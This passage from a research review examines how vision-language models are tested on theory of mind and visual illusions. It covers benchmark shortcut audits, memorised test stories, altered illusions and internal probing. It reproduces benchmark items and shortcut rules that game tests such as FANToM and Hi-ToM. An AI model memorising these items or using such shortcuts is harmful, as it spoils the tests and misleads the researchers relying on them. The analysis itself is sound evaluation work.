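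Explaining a cue correctly also doesn't show that a model saw it, because the question names the cue and the script may suggest how the person feels. When asked whether a cue appeared in the clip, o1 did worse than random guessing and missed clear smiles. A small InternVL model scored 95.6% on that task, but probably by nearly always answering that the cue appeared. The script may also explain how o1 beat the experts at choosing the next line. Some of the clips come from *Friends* and *The Office*, so a model might even have memorized the dialogue.

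*VIBE* (2025) also separates cues that a model invents from real cues that it misreads. On its questions about social scenes, people outscored the best model by 17.2%. Whether an answer counts as a misreading depends partly on the answer key. Motion2Mind's dictionary is mostly Western, but gestures vary across cultures. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) addresses this issue.

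### Explaining what someone meant, and whether blame is fair

The Theory of Mind Booklet is a set of illustrated stories for children, with questions about what a character will do and why. In 2026, researchers extended it into a test for VLMs that covers beliefs, knowledge, desires, emotions, perceptions, intentions, non-literal speech and moral judgement. The model answers in its own words over several turns, rather than choosing from a list of interpretations, and after each answer it is told what actually happened.

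In one story, Mia wipes the table and goes to get a drink. Her brother Tom climbs on the table in muddy shoes and runs away, and their father comes in and gets angry with Mia. The model has to answer whether the father's anger is fair, whether he is angry with Tom, and whether Mia is angry with Tom. All three answers are no, because Mia didn't make the mess and neither she nor her father knows that Tom did.

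The next table gives the share of stories answered correctly, for stories that require the picture:

| | Perception | Intention | Belief, knowledge and morality | Non-literal speech | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68.8% | 40.0% | 25.0% | 56.3% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.9% | 26.8% | 71.8% | 90.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.6% | 29.3% | 71.8% | 76.7% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.6% | 24.4% | 66.7% | 69.8% | 53.7% |
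| GPT-4o | 49.3% | 9.8% | 61.5% | 72.1% | 48.4% |

The human scores come from eight unpaid volunteers. Some overlooked details or gave answers too short to earn credit, so the table can't show that Claude Opus 4.7 understands minds better than people do. The table is more useful for comparing types of question. Most models scored almost perfectly on simple questions about emotions and desires, but all of them did badly on intentions.

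A low score on intentions can reflect a failure of perspective-taking. In one of the intention stories, Marie asks her father for "the big cookie", but from where he stands he can see only a small and a medium one. Most models, including GPT-5.4, predicted that he would pack the big one. After learning that he packed the medium one, they explained that the big one might be too large for a snack. The prediction resembles the egocentric error in the Director Task, and the explanation, though plausible, ignores what the father could see.

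### Near the best humans at describing a scene

Other results are much more favourable to the models. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) collected 100 film stills that show complicated social behaviour. For each still, 20 people wrote a description and others voted for the best one, which became the standard. The researchers then turned each sentence into a list of numbers and compared the lists to measure how close in meaning the other descriptions were to the standard.

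Image-captioning systems from 2017 to 2022 produced worse descriptions than the lowest-ranked human ones. All five newer models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, came close to the top-ranked human descriptions. In one film still, a boy laughs and yelps as a nurse gives him an injection. The 2017 system described "a young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man", while a recent GPT model described the injection and the boy's energetic reaction. The newer models also did about as well as people on 100 photographs that had never been online, so their performance wasn't just due to having seen famous films in training. They rarely miss or invent objects, though they sometimes rely on different parts of a picture than people do.

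This result is compatible with the weak scores on the triangles because film stills contain clues that two triangles and a box do not. A model that recognises a syringe, a uniform or a fire can often infer the situation from what usually happens around such things, which may also have helped models with the everyday intentions in IntentBench. The requests also differed, since Murlidaran and Eckstein asked the models for their best guess at what might be happening, which invites interpretation.

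A description can also match the standard closely while leaving out the mental state. For a still of people fleeing a fire, the human description mentions a woman turning round with a concerned look. Gemini wrote that a woman looks on as people flee from a burning building, which summarizes the scene well but leaves out her concern. On the triangles, a model loses points for leaving out the mental state. Murlidaran and Eckstein checked their measure against human ratings, but only with descriptions from three of the older systems, so the check doesn't show how well the measure handles small differences between good descriptions.

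Removing the objects from scenes with real people would help show how much the models depend on those objects. *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) came close to this by reducing people to moving dots at their joints, which viewers readily recognise as someone sweeping or dancing. Six models, including GPT-5, chose the right action from three options 34% to 41% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and two people averaged 93%. The models' low scores fit the idea that they depend on objects and settings. But each model got only eight small, consecutive frames from the middle of a clip, which may not show enough of the action to recognise it, and this could account for much of the result.

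### Does doing well on one test predict doing well on another?

Zhang and colleagues gave the same nine models both the Director Task and the triangles, and no model resembled typical adults on both. Eight were closer to typical adults than to autistic adults on the Director Task, but closer to autistic adults on the triangles. Gemini 3.0 Pro was closer to autistic adults on both.

These labels are misleading for the Director Task. Zhang and colleagues compared only the gap between judging the director's view and acting on it, which is 0.435 for typical adults and 0.34 for autistic adults. A large gap therefore counts as "typical", even for a model that never moved the right block. Gemini 3.0 Pro made no mistakes, so its gap was zero, which is closer to the autistic adults' 0.34. When they added children and teenagers, six of the eight "typical" models were closer to one of the younger groups.

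The scores are better evidence that a model can have one ability without the other. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest intentionality score on the triangles but never moved the right block unless it was asked about the director's view. Gemini 3.0 Pro always moved the right block, yet its intentionality score was no higher than that of Qwen 3.5 Plus, which never did so without that question. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between the two tests was −0.19. Nine models are too few to rule out a real relationship, but a high score on one test is a poor basis for assuming a high score on the other.

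## How much of the success comes from leaked or superficial cues?

A model that picks the next line of a *Friends* scene may be remembering the script, and one that explains a photograph of a man with a jack may only know what people usually do with jacks. Such answers can be right even if the model hasn't worked out what anyone thinks. In the imaginary test about the woman looking for her keys, a model could gain marks this way by four routes:

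- It read the question and its answer during training.
- The question mentions that she was sitting at her desk, which makes "drawer" a good guess without the clip.
- The correct option is usually the longest one, or the first.
- The keys always start out in the place where she will look, so "name the first place" always works.

### Stories the models may have read before

Published test questions can end up in training data. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 had probably trained on the theory-of-mind tests on which it later matched or beat people. Researchers can check for memorised answers by changing the questions.

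Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, found that a leading model of the time failed false-belief stories it had previously passed after he made small changes to them, such as making a container transparent. Ullman argued that testers should start by assuming that a model lacks the ability, and that striking failures should outweigh a high average score. Memorised answers can produce a high average, but a model that understood beliefs should still pass when the container is transparent.

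As with Sam's transparent popcorn bag, though, the models may have misunderstood the scene rather than the belief. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* to find out which step the models were missing. The models often did not infer that a person who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, spelling out such implications corrects many of the errors. But such hints also come close to giving the answer.

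Newer models do better on altered stories like Ullman's. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on the same kinds of change, because Ullman's are public. With reasoning turned on, Claude got full marks on ten of the 14 questions. With it off, Claude earned only seven of the ten possible marks on those ten.

Almost every model failed the other four questions. GPT-5 got half marks on two of them, and Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini scored zero. Two of the four had a transparent container, and in the other two the object was on top of something instead of inside it. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. Adu should notice the flower as soon as he comes back, because it is in plain view. Claude called the story a "classic false belief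 task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest.

De Haan and colleagues think these questions are hard because they require picturing the room. Claude's remark suggests a simpler explanation, that it recognised the plot and gave the usual answer. Showing a VLM a picture of the room would help decide between the two explanations, since the VLM could then see the flower. The results are best read as examples because there are so few questions.

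There is more evidence that models fall back on the usual answer. De Haan and colleagues also reproduce another team's results on a reworded version of ToMi, a written test modelled on the Sally–Anne task:

| | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| o1 (high effort) | 97.0% | 49.0% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 99.5% | 28.5% |

The two OpenAI reasoning models almost never missed a false belief, but they often attributed a false belief to a character who knew the truth. GPT-4o had the same tendency on Li and colleagues' GridToM videos. Reasoning seems to help models cope with odd wording more than it helps them avoid assuming that someone in a story about a moved object must be mistaken.

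### How to search for shortcuts

A researcher who alters stories by hand will only find the shortcuts she thinks of. In their June 2026 study, Zhong and colleagues had a language model look for them in eight theory-of-mind tests:

1. They took a small sample of questions with their answers, balanced across question types.
2. They asked the language model for simple rules that might produce those answers, such as "name the last container mentioned".
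3. They turned each rule into a short program and ran it on questions outside the sample.
4. They compared its accuracy with a baseline.

The accuracy of a rule h is the share of questions it gets right:

A(h) = questions answered correctly ÷ all questions tried

The baseline A₀ is either the score from random guessing or the score from always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. A rule counts as a shortcut if

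A(h) − A₀ ≥ 0.20

and if luck would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. Zhong and colleagues ran the search three times for each test.

They also checked whether surface features of the options, such as length or words shared with the story, give away the answer. For this they used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) × log [p(z, y) ÷ (p(z) × p(y))]

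Here Z is a surface feature, such as whether an option is the longer one, and Y is whether the option is correct. The sum covers every combination of their values. If length has nothing to do with correctness, p(z, y) equals p(z) × p(y), so each logarithm is zero and the total is zero. Dividing the total by the entropy of Y, which is the uncertainty about correctness before looking at the feature, gives a score between 0 and 1. The researchers averaged the scores of all the features and flagged a test if the average was 0.15 or more.

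Suppose each question has two options and the longer one is correct 75% of the time. The score for length is then 0.19, enough to flag the test if length is the only feature. At 70%, the score is 0.12, which is not enough. But always choosing the longer option would beat guessing by 20 percentage points, so the search for rules could still find the flaw. Averaging can also hide a serious flaw. A feature that reveals every answer scores 1, but averaging it with nine features that score 0 gives only 0.10.

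### What the audit found

Four of the eight tests failed: ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM. All four are text-only. MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, the two tests with video, passed, as did the written tests OpenToM and ToMATO. These are some of the rules that worked:

| Test | Rule | Accuracy where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| FANToM | Reject the option that contains "does not provide" | 100% |
| FANToM | If asked whether someone knows something, answer yes if the excerpt names that person | 85% |
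| ExploreToM | If asked about a room, name the only or most prominent room | 98% |
| ExploreToM | If asked about a container, name the last one mentioned | 72% |
| ToMi | If the question contains "really" or "now", name the final container | 100% |
| Hi-ToM | Name the object's location when the outermost agent left | 95% |

In the four tests that failed, the rules scored more than 10 points higher than GPT-4o, but they are not all equally damaging. The first FANToM rule exploits an accident in how the options were written. The ToMi rule mostly gives the right answer for the right reason, because a question about where the apple really is isn't about anyone's beliefs. It is a problem only if a tester averages such questions with belief questions and calls the result a theory-of-mind score.

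### How the Hi-ToM rule works

Hi-ToM contains questions about nested beliefs (what one person thinks another believes), up to four levels deep. Zhong and colleagues became suspicious when a model they had trained on it scored higher on the deepest questions (over 95%) than on the simplest (89.5%).

Suppose Nathan, Emma and Jack are in a sunroom, where Emma moves some beans from a green crate to a blue pot. Nathan leaves, and Jack moves the beans to a red envelope. Where does Nathan think Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are? The answer is the blue pot, because Nathan last saw the beans there, with Emma and Jack watching. The outermost agent, the person at the start of the chain, is Nathan, so the rule also gives the blue pot, without using Emma or Jack.

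The rule fails if Emma leaves while the beans are still in the crate, Jack then moves them to the pot, and Nathan leaves after that. Nathan knows that Emma missed the move, so he thinks she thinks Jack thinks the beans are in the crate, but the rule gives the pot as the answer. The rule is reportedly 99% accurate on third- and fourth-order questions, which nest three or four beliefs. This implies that such stories are very rare in Hi-ToM.

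A second audit, *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026), makes this doubtful. It counted how many separate events a reader needs to work out every belief in a question. If four people watch a cake being moved and see each other watching, that one event is enough to work out what the first thinks the second thinks the third thinks the fourth thinks. Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions needed four separate events. In 85% of the 120, the correct answer matched either the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location.

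This confirms that most of the questions are easier than they look, but it conflicts with the 99%. The rule's answer is normally the answer to a shorter question, "Where does Nathan think the beans are?" You et al. found that in fourth-order stories where the characters tell each other nothing, the correct answer matched a shorter question's answer or the real location only 89% of the time, so the rule should be right at most 89% of the time. Perhaps the program based its answer on whoever left first, which gives the right answer in both bean stories. That would be less superficial, since it considers who missed what, but it would still fail if Nathan kept watching through a window.

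The answer options in Hi-ToM also affect scores. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 reasoning model scored much higher without the options. It concludes that the models often succeed by matching options instead of reasoning, but in that case removing the options should have lowered the scores. The result is better evidence that the options cause these models to make mistakes.

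### What models learn from tests with shortcuts

A shortcut in a test matters more if a developer trains a model on that test. After Zhong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM, its ExploreToM score rose from 62% to about 95%, but its score on Hi-ToM, a similar task, fell from 44% to about 35%.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained models on ExploreToM and on questions like those in Hi-ToM, with up to three nested beliefs. On questions with four nested beliefs, reinforcement learning raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's score from 24% to 86%. A somewhat larger model nearly doubled its score on Hi-ToM while its responses became 88% shorter, and the smallest models often repeated only their final answer. The larger models did write out who knew what, but a 7-billion-parameter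 model trained only on correct answers, with no reasoning to imitate, scored 94% on the four-belief questions. These results are what we would expect if the questions have a simple solution.

### What passing the audit leaves open

The tests that passed the audit may still contain shortcuts, and the audit's threshold makes this likely. Because MMToM-QA has two options per question, the audit counts a rule as a shortcut only if it scores at least 70%. If the seven question types are equally common, a rule that answers one type perfectly and guesses on the rest scores about 57%, so the audit would miss it. One such rule could be that a person who closes a container without taking anything wants something else.

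The audit also doesn't test whether a model needs the video. Zhong and colleagues measured that separately on MMToM-QA. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *PsycheMME*, made a similar comparison using 1,000 questions about filmed social situations, including questions about what someone needs and when to offer help. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (December 2025) made the same kind of comparison using 394 photographs of people from many cultures. The next table shows the scores, which for the cross-cultural test come from CulturalVQA, one of its three sources of photographs.

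| Test | Model | Without pictures | With pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 39.4% | 45.0% |
| MMToM-QA | The same, after supervised training | 73.0% | 74.3% |
| MMToM-QA | The same, after reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 83.3% |
| PsycheMME | Qwen3.5-9B | 64.0% | 76.5% |
| PsycheMME | MiniCPM-V4.5 | 57.2% | 69.7% |
| Cross-cultural test | Qwen-VL-Chat (2023) | 39.8% | 60.9% |
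| Cross-cultural test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 94.6% | 95.7% |

After supervised training, the model scored 1.3 points higher on MMToM-QA with the video than with text alone, a difference of one or two questions out of roughly 120. After reinforcement learning, the difference was 4.8 points, or about six questions. The test is too small to show that reinforcement learning taught the model to make better use of the video. Zhong and colleagues give no text-only scores for MuMA-ToM.

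A model that scores well here without the video may still be inferring beliefs, because it can do so from the accompanying text. De Haan and colleagues quote results from a version of the test with no video and with letters in place of the names of objects and places, so a model can't rely on knowing that wine is often in cabinets. OpenAI's o1-preview still got 96% on beliefs and 51% on goals, about what GPT-5.4 later scored on the ordinary version. These scores may reflect real inference from a written list of actions, but they are poor evidence that a model can watch someone and work out what she believes.

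Asadi and colleagues make such comparisons by dividing the score without images by the score with them. This ratio is 98% for the model after supervised training and 84% for Qwen3.5-9B on PsycheMME. The ratio can mislead when scores are low, because it doesn't correct for guessing. It is 88% for the untrained model on MMToM-QA, although that model scored below chance both with and without the video.

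### A preference for pleasant answers

On the cross-cultural test, the photographs raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by only 0.2 to 2.5 points, depending on where the photographs came from. In one question, the model has to say how a boy sitting in a basin feels. The options are worried about being outside, comfortable and at ease, bored, or upset that someone is watching. Human raters considered this impossible to answer without the photograph. Three Qwen models that never saw it all chose "comfortable and at ease".

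The cross-cultural study attributes this to a preference for pleasant answers. To avoid demeaning stereotypes, its annotators removed material that showed people as undignified, so most of the correct answers were positive. Developers also train models to be helpful and inoffensive, so a model that can't see the boy may choose the nicest description of him. Changing the order of the options moved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by at most about half a point, so the model wasn't relying on their position.

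The explanation is plausible, but it rests on examples. The researchers could have tested it by scoring a program that always chooses the most positive option, or by writing questions where that option is wrong. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions and options, and it may have left other cues in the wording that a model could use.

The study also shows why testers can't rely on people to judge whether a question needs its picture. Two raters checked 533 of the questions, and the researchers took their ratings to confirm that the test requires looking at the images. But a model that can't see the boy in the basin will still guess how he feels, and usually be right, while a person would decline to guess. A score of 94% or 95% on this test therefore gives almost no information about whether the model can read a face.

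### Right answers from the wrong evidence

Even when a model uses the picture, it may use the wrong part of it. *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?* (Wen, Mainali and Sen, 2025) examines this by asking four models open-ended questions about 30 photographs. The models had to describe what each person was thinking or intending, name the visual cues they had relied on, and predict what would happen next.

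Wen and colleagues report that small models sometimes inferred the right intention from the wrong cues. DeepSeek, for example, failed to recognise the uniforms of firefighters and police officers but still correctly described what they were trying to do. The finding rests on such examples, because each model's total scores for intentions and cues are too similar to show how often this happened. Out of 30 points, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini got about 27 for both, DeepSeek got 17 for intentions and 16.5 for cues, and LLaVA got 7.5 and 8.5.

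None of the four models recognised that a student was cheating in an exam, and they described the student as focused or multitasking. DeepSeek also described bullying as an amusing interaction. These mistakes fit the preference for pleasant answers. They matter more than a wrong guess about a contented child, because a teacher who asks about such a picture probably wants to know about the cheating or the bullying.

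PsycheMME measures the same problem on a larger scale. Each model had to justify its answers, and another model compared the justifications with cues that people had approved. Across the 17 models, about half of the correct answers about when to step in or wait had weak or contradicted support, compared with 8% of correct answers to other single-choice questions. A poor justification doesn't prove that the model reached its answer the wrong way, since the justification may not reflect how the model got there. But people can't rely on these justifications to decide whether to trust an answer about when to step in.

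### Belief reasoning or bookkeeping?

A test can be free of shortcuts and still measure something other than what its designers intended. To predict where Sally will look, a model has to keep track of where the marble is and who is in the room, as well as reason about what Sally believes. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, tried to separate these with a system called PDDL-MIND. It uses a formal language for describing actions and their effects, and works in four steps:

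1. A language model lists the people, places and objects in a story and where everything is at the start.
2. It rewrites the story as a sequence of actions, using only move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell.
3. An ordinary program carries out the actions in order, skips any that are impossible, and records the situation after each one.
4. The language model answers the question using this record.

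The next table shows how GPT-4o did with different amounts of help:

| | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| With the list of actions | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| With the program's record as well | 88.3% | 88.8% |

Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these tests mainly because of poor reading and record-keeping, and much less because of poor reasoning about beliefs. The size of the gain seems to depend on how the researchers present the information. In the original MuMA-ToM study, giving GPT-4o the correct list of actions raised its score only to 53%.

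For beliefs, the conclusion also depends on whether the program's record of what each person has seen and heard counts as bookkeeping. The Sally–Anne test is largely a test of whether someone can work out that Sally didn't see Anne move the marble. A program that works this out has done some of the theory-of-mind reasoning and left GPT-4o little to do but state the answer.

The results for goals are stronger evidence, because the record doesn't include what anyone wants. GPT-4o's score on the goal questions in MMToM-QA still rose from 44% to 86%. Evidently it could infer a good deal about what a person wanted once it had a reliable record of what that person had come across. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o could predict behaviour from goals and beliefs but rarely did so without a procedure to follow.

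Yi and colleagues examined 40 of the remaining mistakes and attributed 13 to a faulty record and 27 to faulty reasoning about beliefs or alternatives. In one of the 27, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there, and GPT-4o concludes that she was looking for chips. The record was correct, so the error was in inferring what she wanted. The best candidates for a test of theory of mind are questions that models still get wrong with a correct record.

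### People use shortcuts too

One reply is that people don't always reason carefully about minds either, and if they use shortcuts, a model shouldn't lose credit for doing the same. The audit of Hi-ToM supports the claim about people. You et al. wrote new stories for a test called HopToM, in which some questions had an easier route to the answer and others required a separate event for every belief. On fourth-order questions, people got 41.7% right when there was an easier route and 6.7% when there wasn't.

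The human pilot was small, with three stories that people couldn't reread while answering. The models had the text in front of them, so the human scores don't show that models are better at the task. Still, most people failed, which shows that removing every shortcut can make a test too hard for most people. Without instructions to reason, GPT-6 Sol fell from 92% on first-order questions to 32.5% on fourth-order ones. This drop is only weak evidence that it lacks theory of mind, because people, who plainly have it, did worse.

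Whether a shortcut counts against a model depends on whether it works outside the test. Someone who sees a man with a jack beside a car and assumes he is changing a tyre hasn't thought hard about the man's mind, but the assumption works on real roads. A model that uses it will usually predict the man's behaviour correctly, which is what the behavioural reading of theory of mind requires. Rejecting the option that contains "does not provide" works only in FANToM, and preferring pleasant answers works only where someone has removed the unpleasant ones, so marks gained in these ways don't indicate how a model will do with real people.

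Useful shortcuts work because people usually act in typical ways for typical reasons, which makes them less reliable for predicting mistakes in unusual situations. Changing a detail, such as "likes" to "dislikes", shows how much a model depends on these typical patterns. When Zhong and colleagues rewrote OpenToM stories so that a small change reversed the correct answer, the score fell from 83% to 66% for the model with supervised training and from 89% to 81% for the one with reinforcement learning. People can miss a changed word too, but they often ask what a particular person will do because that person's situation is unusual.

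## Do the models make the same mistakes as people?

Psychologists learn about perception partly from its errors, and optical illusions are the best-known examples. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles are the same size, but one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. The circle surrounded by small ones looks bigger to most people.

If a VLM answers that this circle is bigger, it may be making the same error as people, or it may be repeating what people say about this figure on the web. If it answers that the circles are equal, it may have compared them correctly, or it may be repeating the textbook answer. Neither answer shows that the model used the circles' actual sizes. Researchers therefore alter famous illusions so that the textbook answer becomes wrong, or use figures that people rarely discuss on the web.

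### Illusions that aren't there

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) made a lookalike of each of ten well-known illusions but removed the deceptive part. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because their arrowheads point in different directions. The lookalike has the same arrowheads, but one line really is much longer. For the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit, the lookalike shows an ordinary duck.

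GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini usually recognised the real illusions, but they also treated most of the lookalikes as illusions. When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", they treated all or nearly all of the lookalikes this way. They even reported illusions in some simple pictures that Ullman had included only to check that the models could compare lengths or brightness. Five other models did poorly on all three kinds of picture.

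The results don't show whether the models share human illusions. Ullman counted an answer to a real illusion as humanlike if the model either gave the illusory answer or explained the illusion, so a model could score well on explanations alone. He also tested no people, though we can safely assume that people can tell a long line from a much shorter one. The lookalikes do show that a model can label a picture an illusion without taking proper account of what is in it.

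### Altered copies of famous illusions

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, gradually altered 27 illusions, for example by making one of the two Ebbinghaus circles larger. They also made control versions without the elements that cause the illusion, such as the surrounding circles. Each model was asked in separate questions whether two things were the same and whether they were different, and it scored only if both answers were right. The right answers were based on what is physically in the picture, so a model that shared the human illusions would do badly on the originals.

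The table shows six of the 15 models.

| | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 87.2% | 9.0% | 93.5% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.2% | 17.8% | 91.7% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |

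GPT-5 answered correctly on the original illusions, which fool people, but incorrectly on altered copies in which something had really changed. Its average accuracy across both was 48%, which on its own would look like guessing. People wouldn't score 100% on the altered copies either, because some of the alterations were too slight to notice reliably. But GPT-5 scored between 0% and 5% on them however strong the alteration was.

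Memory isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-5 also missed about half of the differences in the controls, where there was no famous figure to recognise. To separate the two causes, Sun and colleagues compared how far accuracy fell on the illusions and on the controls:

R = (original illusion − altered illusion) ÷ (original control − altered control)

For GPT-5, R is 87.3 ÷ 44.3, or 1.97, so the alteration reduced its accuracy about twice as much when the famous figure was there. R is 1.01 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.70 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The researchers infer that GPT-5 relies on memory, while the Qwen models mainly have trouble detecting the differences. But a low R doesn't rule out memory, because a model that already misses most differences in the controls can't do much worse on the illusions.

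The researchers also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On the size illusions, this raised GPT-5's accuracy on the altered copies by 64 percentage points but lowered it on the originals by 84. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 21 points on the altered copies and lost 18 on the originals. Sun and colleagues see this as a switch from recalling to looking. However, GPT-5's results would shift the same way if the instruction only made it say "different" more often. Only three of the Qwen models improved on both kinds of picture.

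A newer model can do much better with help. In a competition on original and altered illusions, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) got 90.5% with Claude Opus 4.6 after editing the pictures to remove the illusion, as described in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*. For the Ebbinghaus circles, a program erased the surroundings and laid one circle over a mirror image of the other, so that any difference in size appeared as a ring. Claude then only had to look for the ring, so the score is weak evidence of how it would judge the original figure.

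### Asking how the figure looks

Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines knows that they are equal but still sees one as longer. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested whether models' answers show the same split between knowing and seeing. The study used new drawings of 25 illusions and tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without reasoning.

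The prompts followed a sequence of eight steps. One step asked which line is actually longer, and most of the others asked which line looks longer. Some warned the model about appearances, named the illusion, or stated a false fact before asking how the lines looked. The last step stated the true answer first: "The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer?"

Each illusion also had a reversed version. Swapping the arrowheads in the Müller-Lyer figure, for instance, makes the other line look longer. A model that always answers "top" will therefore choose the line that looks longer to people in half of the pictures. If a model chooses that line much more often than that, its answers must depend on the arrowheads.

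| | Illusory answers about what is true | Illusory answers about looks, with the truth in the prompt | Answers naming the illusory side, as a share of those naming either side | Illusions with a clear effect of the drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 13% | 71% | 55% | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku 5.5 with reasoning | 3% | 81% | 77% | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.4% | 89% | 81% | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with reasoning | 0.6% | 87% | 85% | 16 of 25 |

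The last two columns also come from the prompt that states the truth. They matter more than the second column, because the words "even so" make a model more likely to name one of the lines. Haiku without reasoning often named a side, but it named the illusory one barely more often than the other.

Sonnet's answers, by contrast, mostly followed the drawing. Poor vision can't explain this, because Sonnet almost always noticed a real 10% difference in pictures without arrowheads or other misleading elements. When the prompt falsely said that one line was slightly longer, the answers that named a side still usually named the line that the illusion makes look longer. But in pictures without an illusion, Sonnet usually went along with the false statement.

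For some figures, the models were responding to a familiar shape. The Kanizsa triangle consists of three notched discs that seem to mark the corners of a white triangle. When the notches faced outwards, so that people see no triangle, the models still reported one at least 90% of the time. The Ouchi pattern seems to shimmer, and the models also reported movement in a version altered to remove that effect.

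Watanabe points out that the models may just have learned how people describe such figures. Asking how something looks may also lead a model to report what people generally see. Being able to distinguish that from what is actually there is different from making the same mistakes as people. The study collected no human answers and covered only two models, both from one company. It also didn't test illusions that contained a real difference, which GPT-5 had failed on, so it doesn't show that newer models have overcome that problem.

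### A figure the models don't recognise

*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026), another study led by Watanabe, examines a little-known figure. The figure shows a short line sloping upwards inside a circle at the lower left, with eleven dots down the right edge. If the line continued, it would hit the top dot, but people expect it to hit a lower one. This fits a 1968 finding that people see nearly horizontal lines as closer to horizontal than they are.

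The researchers asked 131 people which dot the line would hit, once counting from the top and once from the bottom. They asked five models the same questions 60 times each and combined the two answers into an illusion score:

score = [(dot from the top − 1) + (11 − dot from the bottom)] ÷ 2

The score is the average distance from the correct answers, 1 and 11, and ranges from 0 (both correct) to 10. People's average answers were 4.65 and 6.36, so their average score was (3.65 + 4.64) ÷ 2, or 4.15.

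| | Dot from the top (correct: 1) | Dot from the bottom (correct: 11) | Illusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65 | 6.36 | 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 5.40 | 4.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.78 | 4.86 | 4.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 5.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 5.00 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 2.48 | 7.78 |

When counting from the top, only six of the 131 people chose the correct dot, and the models chose it in two of 299 trials. The models are unlikely to have remembered this figure. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did not name it in any of 80 attempts, although the three commercial ones usually named famous illusions correctly.

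Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce the human bias, but the scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Because the correct dot is at the very top, any error is in the same direction as the human bias. A model that picked dots at random, or always picked the middle dot, would average 6 on both questions and score 5. Three of the five models scored within 0.2 of 5.

If a model had a particular dot in mind, its two answers should add up to 12, as with the third from the top and the ninth from the bottom. People's answers add up to 11.0 on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6's to 8.3. Claude typically chose about the fourth dot from the top and about the fourth from the bottom, which are different dots, so it may just tend to give small numbers. Gemini and GPT-5.5 Instant were more consistent, and both chose dots well below the ones people chose. They may have a stronger form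 of the human bias, or be bad at extending lines for some other reason.

### Where the answer changes inside one model

The researchers could look inside Qwen2.5-VL-32B because it is an open model. They first tested whether its vision encoder registers the slope of the line, using linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal numbers. They trained the probes on 68 versions of the figure, with lines at 17 different angles.

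The probes recovered the angle to within about 2° on average and the correct dot to within about 0.7 of a dot. The model's own answers were off by 4.2 dots counting from the top and 5.6 counting from the bottom. The language model therefore receives accurate information about the line but doesn't use it properly.

To find out what happens next, the researchers used a method called the logit lens. A language model processes its input in layers, 64 in this case, and normally only the last layer's output becomes a word. The logit lens also converts the output of an earlier layer into words, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer.

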